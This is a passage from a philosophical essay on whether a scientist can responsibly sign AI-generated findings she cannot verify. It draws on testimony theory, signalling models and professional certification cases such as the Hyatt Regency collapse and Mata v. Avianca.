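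Suppose the chemist shows the claim to a second AI system. If it would confirm 90% of the first system's true findings and 90% of its false ones, its agreement should leave her confidence at 70%. If it would instead confirm only 30% of the false ones, then out of 100 findings it would confirm 63 true ones and 9 false ones, and its agreement should raise her confidence to 63 in 72, or about 88%. To tell which kind of system she has, she would need to know how often it confirms the first system's false findings.

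Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about opinions that aren't independent is not true in general. One reason to be careful with it is that followers sometimes choose whom to follow. If a sensible person has compared six gurus and picked one, her choice is some evidence about him, even if she then agrees with everything he says. The chemist may be a follower of this kind.

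### When the source is a machine

*Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (Wagenknecht 2014) distinguishes two ways of depending on a colleague. A scientist's dependence is opaque if she lacks the expertise to do her colleague's part of the work or to assess it in depth, and translucent if she has that expertise. The chemist depends translucently on a student who took some of her measurements, since she could have taken them herself, and opaquely on the co-author who ran the statistics. Many cases fall between the two. For example, she may know enough statistics to follow the general approach but not enough to notice that the co-author used the wrong correction.

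The chemist's dependence on the AI system is also opaque, but the statistics are opaque only to her, and a statistician could check them. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced a stronger notion for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all the steps and other elements that matter to whether its results are justified. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know them all. A climate simulation may carry out more arithmetic than anyone could follow in a lifetime, so it is essentially opaque to every human. The chemist's derivation may be essentially opaque too, or a better theorist may be able to follow it.

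If nobody can follow the derivation, neither of Hardwig's two descriptions fits the claim very well. The chemist can know it vicariously only if the system knows it, and it is doubtful that a program knows anything. The community can know it only if its members have all the evidence between them, and none of them understands the ninth step. Even if the chemist had a printout of the derivation, the community would not have the evidence in Hardwig's sense, because nobody could follow it.

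Scientists who rely on work they lack the expertise to assess can still question the colleagues who did it. In a field study that Miller and Freiman describe, Wagenknecht found that researchers assessed collaborators by asking them to clarify their work and judging the replies. The chemist can question an AI system too. But Goldman warns that even a human expert's quick, smooth answers may show only practice at debating, and an AI system can give smooth answers on almost anything. She learns more from an answer she can compare with her own measurements.

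### Believing someone because they give their word

The reasons considered so far for believing a source have all been signs that it is likely to be right. *Getting told and being believed* (Moran, 2005) defends the assurance view, on which telling people something also gives them another kind of reason to believe it. When I tell you something, I freely vouch for it and invite you to believe me, rather than leaving you to treat my words as a clue. Moran builds on Paul Grice's comparison of showing a man a photograph of his wife behaving too familiarly with someone else and drawing him a picture of the same scene. The man can learn something from the photograph regardless of what I meant by showing it to him, but the drawing gives him a reason for belief only if he realises that I am trying to tell him something.

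On this view, an AI system's output is closer to the photograph, though it looks like a person telling us something. If COPE is right that these systems can't take responsibility, they can't vouch for what they output, and a reader who believes a claim because the system seems to vouch for it has misunderstood what he is reading. He may still have a good reason to believe the claim, but that reason has to be evidence, such as the system's track record.

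By signing, the chemist gives her word, and her readers can complain to her if she was careless. But it is hard to see how her word gives them a reason to believe the claim unless she could tell whether it was true. If I assure you that a coin I haven't looked at came down heads, you can hold me to my word, but heads is no more likely than before. The chemist is well placed to vouch for the record, her own measurements and how she used the system. Her assurance about these is worth having because readers mostly can't check them.

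Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists don't need to trust each other. They can rely on a colleague, which means acting on the assumption that he can speak from good reasons and is trying to, without assuming that he has succeeded. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters although they rarely hit more than 350 balls in 1,000. Someone who relies on a report in this way believes only that it might be true. This suits the chemist, who should treat her claim as a good bet and not as settled. But Machery is writing about people, and it isn't clear that an AI system tries to have good reasons, so the chemist would have to look instead at what its developers trained it to do and how they tested it.

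### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) drop the requirement that the source have intentions or reasons. On their view, computational reliabilism, a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time, even if it is essentially opaque to her. To assess reliability, programmers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly, and scientists can compare its output with measurements or see whether the result survives changes in the assumptions. Durán and Formanek also accept earlier successes and failures and expert judgement as evidence.

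People already trust thermometers in much this way. Few of us could explain exactly how a digital one works, but anyone can check whether it reads 0°C in iced water.

The chemist has less to go on than someone running a simulation. People usually write down a simulation's equations first, so they can check the program against them, whereas the AI system was free to choose the steps of its derivation. She could run the system again with slightly different instructions, but it might make the same mistake each time, so she has to rely mainly on its record. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* adds that confirming an AI system's reliability requires a check that doesn't rest wholly on the systems under test. If another AI system had decided which of the hundred findings held up, the figure of 70 would be only as reliable as that system.

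It is also hard to say which process has to be reliable. The system may do well on chemistry in general, badly on reaction mechanisms, and well on mechanisms at low temperatures, so the chemist has to decide which of these track records to use when judging a particular claim. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism.

### What 70 successes in 100 can support

Let r be the rate at which the system's findings of this kind hold up in the long run. If the hundred cases are independent, a 95% confidence interval for r contains every rate that satisfies

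|0.70 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/100).

The square root is the typical distance between the long-run rate and the proportion in a sample of 100. Solving for r gives an interval from about 60% to 78%. With 700 successes in 1,000 cases, the interval would shrink to about 67% to 73%.

The interval accounts only for luck in the sample, and it applies to the chemist's new claim only if that claim belongs with the other hundred. Suppose she goes back through them and finds that 80 were routine extensions of known results, of which 64 held up, while 20 proposed something general and new, of which 6 held up. Her claim is general and new, so the relevant record is 6 in 20, or 30%, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. She should now think the claim is probably false, although the system and its overall record of 70 in 100 haven't changed.

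She can't solve this by choosing only the most similar cases. If only two of the hundred involved the same kind of reaction at the same temperatures, she can learn very little from them, however they turned out. A larger class gives her more cases, but they resemble hers less. There is no formula for balancing the two. She has to judge which differences matter in chemistry, and her expertise helps her do that even though she can't follow the derivation.

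### Does AI leave a gap that human experts do not?

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* accepts that scientists have always depended on each other, but argues that depending on AI can be different. When a physicist relies on a statistician, somebody in the scientific community understands the statistics, and others can question her, contest her claims and hold her accountable. If no human understands an AI system's output, the community's understanding has a gap. The paper attributes to Ortmann the contrary view that relying on AI requires only that its reliability be established. It replies that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding.

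This reply gives scientists a reason to keep working on the derivation, but no reason to think the chemist shouldn't believe the conclusion. The paper also points out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding its mechanism. They had excellent reason to believe it worked, because they could see their patients lose consciousness. The chemist is worse off than those doctors, because she lacks any direct test of the claim as well as an explanation.

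Understanding also matters to belief when it helps someone tell where a method will work and where it will fail. A statistician who understands a method can tell that a particular sample is too small for it, even if it has worked in 70 of 100 other cases. Lack of understanding is therefore most serious when the system's record is mediocre or its past cases may not resemble the present one, and the chemist has both problems. If the system had been right in 999 of 1,000 closely similar cases, a human who understood the derivation might add very little to anyone's confidence.

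The same gap can arise when the source is a person. In 1913, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan sent G. H. Hardy pages of formulas with almost no proofs. Many were correct, but some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong. Anyone who believed one of the unproved formulas because others were correct was in roughly the chemist's position. Mathematicians could cope with one Ramanujan, and spent decades proving the results he left. They may not cope as well with AI systems that produce such results by the hundred, so the argument seems stronger as a warning about quantity than as a claim about machines.

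### What the chemist can know, and whether readers need her

The chemist can know the system's record and roughly how far it supports the claim. If the system is right 70% of the time, she doesn't know that the claim is true. If it were right 999 times in 1,000, it is less clear whether she would know. Someone who holds one of 1,000 lottery tickets has the same odds of losing, yet many philosophers deny that he knows he has lost before he hears the result. The comparison is imperfect because a ticket carries no information about the draw, whereas a system with that record presumably gives different answers when the facts differ. For a reliabilist like Kappel, that may be enough for knowledge.

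Her readers could often reach the same conclusion without her. If the company published the derivation and the hundred earlier cases, another chemist could study them and also arrive at 70%.

She may still know things about this particular result that the published record leaves out. If she ran the system twelve times and only one run gave this result, a record compiled from single runs doesn't apply to it. Readers can learn this only if she tells them, and then they are relying on ordinary human testimony about something she was in a position to know.

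A scientist who signs an AI system's findings may be good enough at rejecting false ones that 85 in 100 of the claims she signs hold up. But readers could use this only if they saw her record as well as the system's, and very few scientists have signed enough AI findings to have a record.

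## What a reputation at stake tells the reader

Readers who don't know a signer's track record often still know roughly what she stands to lose. A professor with thirty years of careful work is unlikely to risk her reputation on a claim she doubts. Her signature then shows that she believes the claim, and if her judgement is good, her belief is evidence for it even if readers never learn her reasons.

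The same reasoning applies to a coin toss. Suppose you don't know whether I have looked at the coin, and I offer to pay you £1,000 if it is tails, in return for £10 if it is heads. You would probably suspect that I had looked. Such reasoning is the best argument that an endorsement can support a claim, and not just identify someone to blame.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists have studied when to believe people who benefit from being believed. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* but the second group only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. The more productive applicants will get the education,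 because it leaves them with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 instead of 1. The less productive won't, because it would leave them with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

The signal works only if it is easier to send for people who have the quality it is supposed to indicate. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

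However, a signal can be reliable without honest people losing anything by sending it. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which some tried to convince others that they were of high quality. Whether the signals were honest depended much more on the extra cost of faking them than on what they cost high-quality players. The signals were very reliable even when high-quality players received money for sending them, as long as faking was expensive enough. Similarly, a signature takes a second to write and doesn't harm the signer later if the claim is true.

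Cheap talk is communication with no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that it can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things, but that the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. For example, suppose the strength of a finding is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A reader wants to judge it correctly, and the author wants him to judge it 0.1 too high. He won't believe an exact figure, because he expects her to exaggerate. But she can credibly tell him whether the strength is above or below 0.3, and he will then guess the middle of that range, 0.65 or 0.15. If the strength is exactly 0.3, she would like him to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both. She therefore prefers the higher guess when the strength is above 0.3 and the lower guess when it is below, so she has no reason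 to lie. If she wanted him to judge it too high by 0.25 or more, nothing she said would be credible.

Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, models messages that carry a penalty if they are false. As the penalty shrinks, the model approaches pure cheap talk. A signature could be almost worthless or very informative, depending on what happens to people who sign false claims.

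### Do people penalise misplaced confidence?

*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people who commit themselves to a message lose trust when the message is wrong. In three of the four experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but after learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. In two of the experiments, an adviser whom people had followed for his confidence lost more trust when he was wrong than one they had followed for his competence.

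People also care whether the confidence was justified. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, asked 108 people to rate two witnesses to a car accident, both of whom had identified the wrong passenger. The confident witness's credibility fell from 4.38 to 2.67 on a six-point scale when participants learned of the mistake. It recovered to 4.07 when they learned that the passenger had an identical twin. In a second experiment with 109 people, both witnesses were right, but participants learned that the witnesses could only have seen the passenger's back. The confident witness's rating dropped from 4.79 to 3.43, below that of the unconfident witness.

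These judgements were about invented witnesses, not scientists with careers to protect, but they suggest that a signer can lose trust for making a false claim, or even a true one if readers discover that she was guessing.

But a person who risks her reputation on a claim may be overconfident. According to the research review in *Trust is a two way street*, people take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, although the two have little or no relation. A chemist who is certain of a claim because a demonstration impressed her will gladly stake her name on it. So the reader can tell from the stake how sure the signer is, but he needs other reasons to think she judges such claims well.

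### A model of the decision to sign

Suppose the chemist gains *B* by signing a claim, in credit or career prospects. If the claim is false, someone exposes it with probability *d*, and she then loses *L*. If she thinks the claim is true with probability *p*, her expected gain from signing is

*B* − (1 − *p*)*dL*.

She gains nothing by declining, so if she cares only about these costs and benefits, she signs when

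*p* > 1 − *B*/(*dL*).

With *B* = 1, *L* = 10 and *d* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.8. A reader who knew these figures and trusted her judgement could infer from her signature that the claim was at least 80% likely to be true.

But if the chemist has only the system's record of 70 successes in 100, she never signs, because her expected gain would be 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. Spence's condition fails here because she can't tell which claims are false. Signing a false claim harms her more than signing a true one, but her expected loss is 1.5 for every claim.

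Now suppose she can check the system's claims against unpublished measurements of her own. The check passes 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 665 of the 700 true ones pass, and so do 120 of the 300 false ones. A claim that passes is true with probability 665/785, or about 0.85, which is above her threshold, so she signs it. She rejects the 215 claims that fail, of which only 35 are true. A reader who sees her signature can raise his confidence in the claim from 0.70 to about 0.85.

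Doing this gains her an average of 0.785 − 0.12 × 5 = 0.185 per claim, so she will run the check if it costs her less than that.

If false claims are harder to expose and *d* falls to 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.5. She can now sign everything unchecked and gain 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 per claim. With the check she would gain 0.785 − 0.12 × 2 = 0.545. The check is still worth running if it costs less than the difference, 0.145. If it costs more, she signs everything unchecked, and readers learn nothing from her signature that they couldn't have learned from the system's record.

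| Chance of exposure | Her check | What she signs | Probability that a signed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | Nothing | No signed claims |
| 0.5 | Costs less than 0.185 | Claims that pass | About 0.85 |
| 0.2 | Costs less than 0.145 | Claims that pass | About 0.85 |
| 0.2 | None, or costs more than 0.145 | Everything | 0.70 |

Readers may not be able to tell which row they are in. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studies a related problem by extending Sobel and Crawford's model to speakers who choose what information to pay for before they speak. (Whether real people check more when they expect to answer for their judgements is an empirical matter.)

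### A stake works only through what the signer can find out

Increasing the penalty doesn't help the chemist who has no way to check her claims. She is 70% confident in every claim whether she stands to lose 10 or 10,000, so she will sign either all of them or none. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a model in which punishing deception harshly enough is sufficient to make signals reliable. Harsh punishment gives a liar a reason to tell the truth, but it can't help an honest person who can't tell which claims are true.

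If a company with a valuable reputation takes responsibility for hundreds of mathematical results, readers have some reason to suspect that it checked them. They would learn more by asking how the company checked them and how many false results the check would have caught.

A signer who hasn't followed a derivation may still know which systems are reliable. Suppose half the findings in her field come from a system that is right 90% of the time and half from one that is right 50% of the time. An outsider who can't tell the two apart should be 70% confident in a finding chosen at random. If the chemist knows which system is which and her threshold for signing is 80%, she signs only findings from the better one, so her signature should raise his confidence to 90%. She could also have given him this information by publishing the system's name and record, and her signature would then add nothing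 to what he knows about the system's reliability.

A signer can also be useful after publication by investigating complaints and correcting errors. Suppose that if she does this, half of false claims get corrected within two years, and true claims never do. A reader who finds no correction after two years can raise his confidence in a claim from 0.70 to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.15), or about 0.82. If she ignores complaints and only a tenth of false claims get corrected, finding no correction should raise his confidence only to about 0.72.

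A large penalty for being wrong also gives her a reason to keep quiet about errors. If nobody else has noticed the mistake, she may bring the whole of *L* on herself by reporting it. Colleagues could reduce this problem by penalising errors that people report themselves much less than errors that others expose. Pozzi and Mazzarella's first experiment suggests that people are mostly willing to forgive a confident mistake if there was good evidence behind it.

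### Does it matter that an expert produced the text?

In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, gave an argument that doesn't depend on penalties. As quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he holds that the fact that an expert wrote a text "is evidence that the view is worth thinking about", and better evidence than if an AI system had written the same words. An argument is equally good whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and often can't judge the details of work slightly outside their specialism. So they need evidence about the quality of the evidence, and they use the author's name for this much as they use the name of a journal.

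Schwitzgebel thinks that experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not know they have. Someone who reads and approves an AI-written text is liable to accept an approximate word where she would have searched for the right one if she were writing it herself. He concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't oppose all use of AI in writing.

If he is right, readers have less reason to work through the chemist's derivation than if a colleague had produced it. She has given it only the "passive after-the-fact assent" he warns about, without being able to follow it. One reader who commented on the argument says he used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense if he struggled with it long enough, but he had no such confidence when Claude, an AI system, wrote the passage.

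The chemist's decision to publish this finding gives readers some reason to look at it, because she knows which questions matter in her field. But a finding can deserve attention because it would be important if true, so her interest in it doesn't necessarily make it more than 70% likely.

Other commenters doubt that the argument supports a rule for journals. One points out that publication in a leading journal may be such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Another replies that papers in the same journal vary greatly, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than the referees. The more practical objection is that journals have no public way to verify that a person wrote a paper, and would have to rely on pledges and guesswork. A pledge that nobody can check is weak evidence, because authors who used AI could make it as easily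 as those who didn't.

### Late exposure, shared blame and overcaution

The strongest reason to doubt that reputations protect readers is that errors can take a long time to surface. In 2021, 39 years after the original paper on cheap talk, Kono and Kandori reported in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* that one of its proofs contained incorrect statements. The theorem was correct, and they supplied a sound proof. A signer may care little about a reputational loss that far off. If the chemist regards a loss in twenty years as a third as bad as an immediate one, her threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and she will sign on the system's record alone.

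Readers don't have to wait for a claim to fail, though, if they can find out how the signer checked it. According to *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, the organisers of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, required authors to submit a video explaining their paper, removed anonymity and limited each author to five submissions. An author who can't explain her paper risks immediate embarrassment, whether or not its conclusion is true. This kind of stake depends on her own understanding, which she knows about.

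Sharing the blame weakens the incentive too. Suppose five co-authors each get full credit for a paper but would bear only a fifth of the loss, so *L* is 2 for each. With *d* = 0.5, the threshold falls to zero. Each would sign a claim even if it had failed the chemist's check, so the check would be useless to them. If they also split the credit five ways, the threshold would return to 0.8. Blame may not fall evenly either, since a junior researcher can rarely hold a powerful professor accountable for a mistake. *Moral trust & scientific collaboration* (2013) argues that, for this reason, scientists with little power can't rely on their colleagues' self-interest and sometimes have to trust their moral motives. A conscientious signer might check her claims even when it was against her interest, but readers would have to know something about her character to count on it.

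Penalties can also be too high. If *L* rises from 10 to 14, with *d* = 0.5, the chemist's threshold becomes about 0.86. Claims that pass her check are only about 85% likely to be true, so she stops signing. Readers are spared 120 false claims in every 1,000, but they lose her endorsement of 665 true ones. Exposing errors more often, by raising *d* to 0.7 while *L* stays at 10, gives the same threshold.

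Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021) find a similar limit in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, which models journal submissions by authors who know how good their papers are. Suppose publication in a top journal is worth 10 more than publication elsewhere, and the journal accepts 60% of good papers and 20% of poor ones. A submission cost between 2 and 6 will deter authors from submitting poor papers but not good ones, and a cost above 6 will deter all submissions. If the journal accepts good and poor papers at the same rate, no submission cost can keep out only the poor ones.

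Refusing to sign may be the right decision when a false claim could hurt people. A high penalty also favours signers with better checks. If the chemist found a check that passed 95% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, the claims that passed would be about 92% likely to be true, and she could sign them even with *L* at 14.

Signers may instead protect themselves by hedging everything. In Pozzi and Mazzarella's second experiment, the unconfident witness lost no credibility when he turned out to be right. If readers never penalise excessive doubt, a cautious author can attach the same "this may be wrong" to a claim she thinks 95% likely and to one she thinks 55% likely, and readers can't tell them apart. She can avoid this by giving a probability for each claim. Readers can later compare these probabilities with how many of her claims held up.

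## How professions sign for work they did not fully check

Engineers, lawyers, company directors and chief executives often sign documents that other people mostly prepared. They have rules about how much checking is enough, whereas a paper's author largely has to decide for herself. Courts and licensing boards have had decades to work out what happens when somebody signs without following those rules. The rules discussed here are all American.

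### The engineer's seal

A licensed engineer puts a personal seal on the drawings she issues. In Alabama, an engineer who seals and signs a document certifies that she is competent in the subject and responsible for the work, according to a survey of state law by the firm Baker Donelson. She doesn't have to do all the work herself, but she must be in "responsible charge" of it, which under the Alabama Administrative Code means direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility.

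The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes "responsible charge" to mean that an engineer is involved from conception to completion. According to NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017), reviewing finished drawings she did not help develop is not enough. In North Carolina, she must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that she knows the work. Under the state rule, as reproduced by Justia, she must prove that she was in responsible charge if anyone questions it. An engineer must therefore be able to answer for the claim itself, and not only for her reliance on whoever produced it.

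NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* prohibits engineers from signing anything in a subject they aren't competent in, or anything prepared outside their direction and control. One engineer can still sign for a whole project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment sign and seal their own. This closely resembles the local requirement that Levy considers for scientific authors.

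### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes in detail who had checked what. Jack Gillum, the president of the structural engineering firm, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, was in direct charge of the project.

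In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway beneath it, and each walkway hung from the rods separately. The steel fabricator, Havens, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. This doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections, just as a person hanging from a rope has to grip hard enough for two if a second person holds their ankles instead of the rope.

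Duncan approved it, apparently without calculating whether the connections could take the load. He testified that he had meant Havens to design them, but his drawings looked like finished designs, so Havens assumed Duncan had already designed the connections. The detailer who worked on the fabrication drawings made the same assumption and did no calculations either, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2007). A technician at Gillum's firm noticed the change and asked about it, and Duncan told him it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Gillum later said he had not personally checked all the calculations and had relied on his project engineer and design team.

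The federal investigation, published by the agency now called NIST, concluded that the connection failed at only 31% of the load that a connection designed to the city's building code should have withstood. Even the original arrangement would have had only about 60% of the expected strength.

The engineers had one more chance to find the error when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid the firm an extra fee to check the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

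### What the court held Gillum to

The Missouri licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the revocations. The Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) also accepted Gillum's surrender of his Wisconsin registration.

Gillum argued that he could not be responsible for Havens's drawings because he had no authority over the people who made them. The chemist might say the same about the AI system's derivation. The judges held that under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any of a project's plans is responsible for the whole project unless he attaches a statement specifying which documents he vouches for and disclaiming the rest. Gillum had attached no such statement. He also argued that engineers customarily leave such connections to fabricators, but the judges held that custom cannot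 override a statute. They called his duty non-delegable, meaning that he could give the work to someone else but would still be responsible for it.

That made Gillum responsible for Duncan's failures. The licensing authorities also found Gillum himself grossly negligent because he sealed a drawing without reviewing it or making sure that somebody else had. So he could leave the calculation to someone else only if he knew that someone competent had done it.

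Duncan's misconduct was closer to what the chemist does if she signs without hedging. One of the architects testified that when he asked Duncan whether the two sets of rods were safe, Duncan assured him that they were. The authorities treated this assurance as misconduct whether Duncan knew it was false or didn't know whether it was true. The chemist has more to go on than Duncan did, because she has the system's record.

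The hotel's third-floor walkway never fell, but it had a high probability of failing during the life of the building, and the board brought charges over it as well. The judges held that the engineers could be disciplined as soon as the faulty design went into the building, whether or not anything later collapsed. So a licensing board can treat a lucky signer and an unlucky one alike, as it should if the argument about the two equally reckless chemists is right. But this board filed its complaint in 1984, after the other two walkways had collapsed and killed people, and it might never have investigated if all three had stayed up.

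### Sealing plans that an AI system drew

Engineers have been sealing computer-produced work for decades. In 1990, NSPE's ethics board decided that an engineer could seal drawings made with computer-aided design software if she or people under her direction had prepared them. The board also wanted her to have enough training to know the software's limitations.

The same board applied this approach to AI in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which concerns an environmental engineer who used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce design plans for the same site. She checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles. She gave the plans only a cursory look, and her client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them. The board concluded that the report was under her direction and control, though she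 should have obtained permission before putting the client's data into the system and should have cited technical sources. It found that she had not been in responsible charge of the plans.

This seems to conflict with the society's own definition of responsible charge. The engineer wrote prompts and then reviewed a finished draft, and reviewing after the fact is not supposed to count. The board seems to have accepted it because she knew the subject and could judge each statement in the report. The board compares an AI system to an engineering intern, whose recommendations the engineer should challenge and whose results she should understand. The chemist can challenge the system's derivation, but she won't understand the result.

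State licensing bodies have reached similar conclusions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, which the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent to engineers in the state in January 2026, includes a 2025 statement by NCEES, a national body for the licensing boards. The statement, which is not law in Idaho, says that engineers should check AI output independently and must not use AI to practise outside their competence. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors set a stricter standard in its 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer there must be capable of "reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Under that standard, she can use AI to save time but not to do work she couldn't have done alone, which is what the chemist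 wanted it for.

Architects have seals too, but no single binding method for verifying AI-assisted work, according to Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026). An architect who wants to check such work properly therefore has to decide what a proper check involves.

### Lawyers and reasonable inquiry

A lawyer who signs a document for a US federal court certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that she has made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". She also certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, the legal arguments are at least not frivolous and the factual claims have evidence behind them. She may include a factual claim she can't yet back with evidence if she labels it as one that further investigation will probably support. The chemist could label her own claim in much the same way.

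In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges could sanction only the lawyer who signed a document, not his firm. Justice Scalia reasoned that the signer cannot leave it to a trusted subordinate or partner to check that the document is sound, because by signing he tells the court that he has applied his own judgement to it. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible in most cases, but the signer's duty remains.

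In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and six of the cases he cited did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and accepted its answer that it was. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had known him for more than 25 years, signed the brief without looking up any of the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, and he treated them more harshly because they kept defending the cases after opposing counsel reported being unable to find them.

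In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. He fined the lawyer who had drafted it with AI $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motion and they hadn't read it.

But anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists. These lawyers could have checked, just as the journal editor could have read any one of the proofs, so the judges didn't have to decide what a lawyer should do about an argument she could not check.

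The American Bar Association advised in a 2024 formal opinion on generative AI that the amount of checking a lawyer should do depends on the tool and the task. If she has an AI system summarise a large number of contracts, she doesn't necessarily have to read them all, provided she has tested the system on a smaller set by reading those contracts herself and found its summaries accurate. She can then rely on a track record that she compiled herself on documents of the same kind, and she can still read any contract that worries her.

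### Directors and the experts they name

A company that sells securities to the public in the United States has to file a registration statement describing its business and finances. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors and everyone who signed the statement if it is materially false. The company has almost no defence, but the others can escape liability by showing due diligence. The diligence required depends on who wrote the false part.

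For most of the document, a director must show that he made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe its statements were true. For a part that a named expert prepared or certified, such as audited accounts, he doesn't have to investigate. He must show only that he did not believe that part was false and had no reasonable ground to. The expert must consent in writing to being named, and investors can sue the expert over that part.

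*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) concerned a builder of bowling alleys that went bankrupt about a year and a half after selling bonds. One of its directors, Auslander, had joined the board about a month before the sale, asked a few general questions and relied on the answers. The court excused him for errors in the audited 1960 figures because he had reason to think that the auditors, Peat Marwick, were competent. It held him liable for errors elsewhere because he had not investigated them. The judge also rejected an argument by directors that the whole registration statement was the work of experts because lawyers had drafted it.

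Peat Marwick was liable too, because its reviewer had asked the managers whether anything important had changed since the audit and had accepted their answers without checking them. Auslander could safely rely on an expert who turned out to have been careless, because the investors could recover damages from the expert. Deferring to another speaker works in much the same way on Brandom's account of assertion.

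The company's two founders had little education and may not have understood what they signed. The judge held that this made no difference, because a director's liability does not depend on whether he read or understood the document. Section 11 can therefore make a signer legally liable even when he would otherwise have only nominal responsibility.

### Chief executives and chains of certification

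After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. Each states that he has reviewed the report and that, based on his knowledge, it contains no materially false statement. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses. An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it is false faces up to 20 years in prison.

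No chief executive of a large company can check its accounts personally, so many companies have built chains of sub-certification, though the Act doesn't require them. A plant accountant signs for the plant's figures, a division's controller signs for the division's, and so on up. Hardwig's condition on chains of trust applies here too, so the signatures are worth having only if someone at the bottom knows whether the stock is in the warehouse.

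Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. His defence would have helped an engineer like Gillum much less, because Gillum's duty covered work he had never looked at. An officer certifies only what he knows, so a prosecutor has to prove that he knew about the fraud.

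Researchers have also tested whether investors learn anything from certification. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. If investors had learned something from these oaths, share prices should have moved when a company's officers signed or failed to. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found essentially no such effect. But Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified the accounts, with larger gains at banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to assess.

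Certification could still be useful even though share prices didn't react to it. Investors may already have known which companies had trouble with their accounts. Nearly everyone signed, so investors could learn little from a signature about which accounts were good. Officers may also have checked more carefully because they had to swear, which would improve the accounts without making the share price jump on the day of the oath.

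### What the signers have in common

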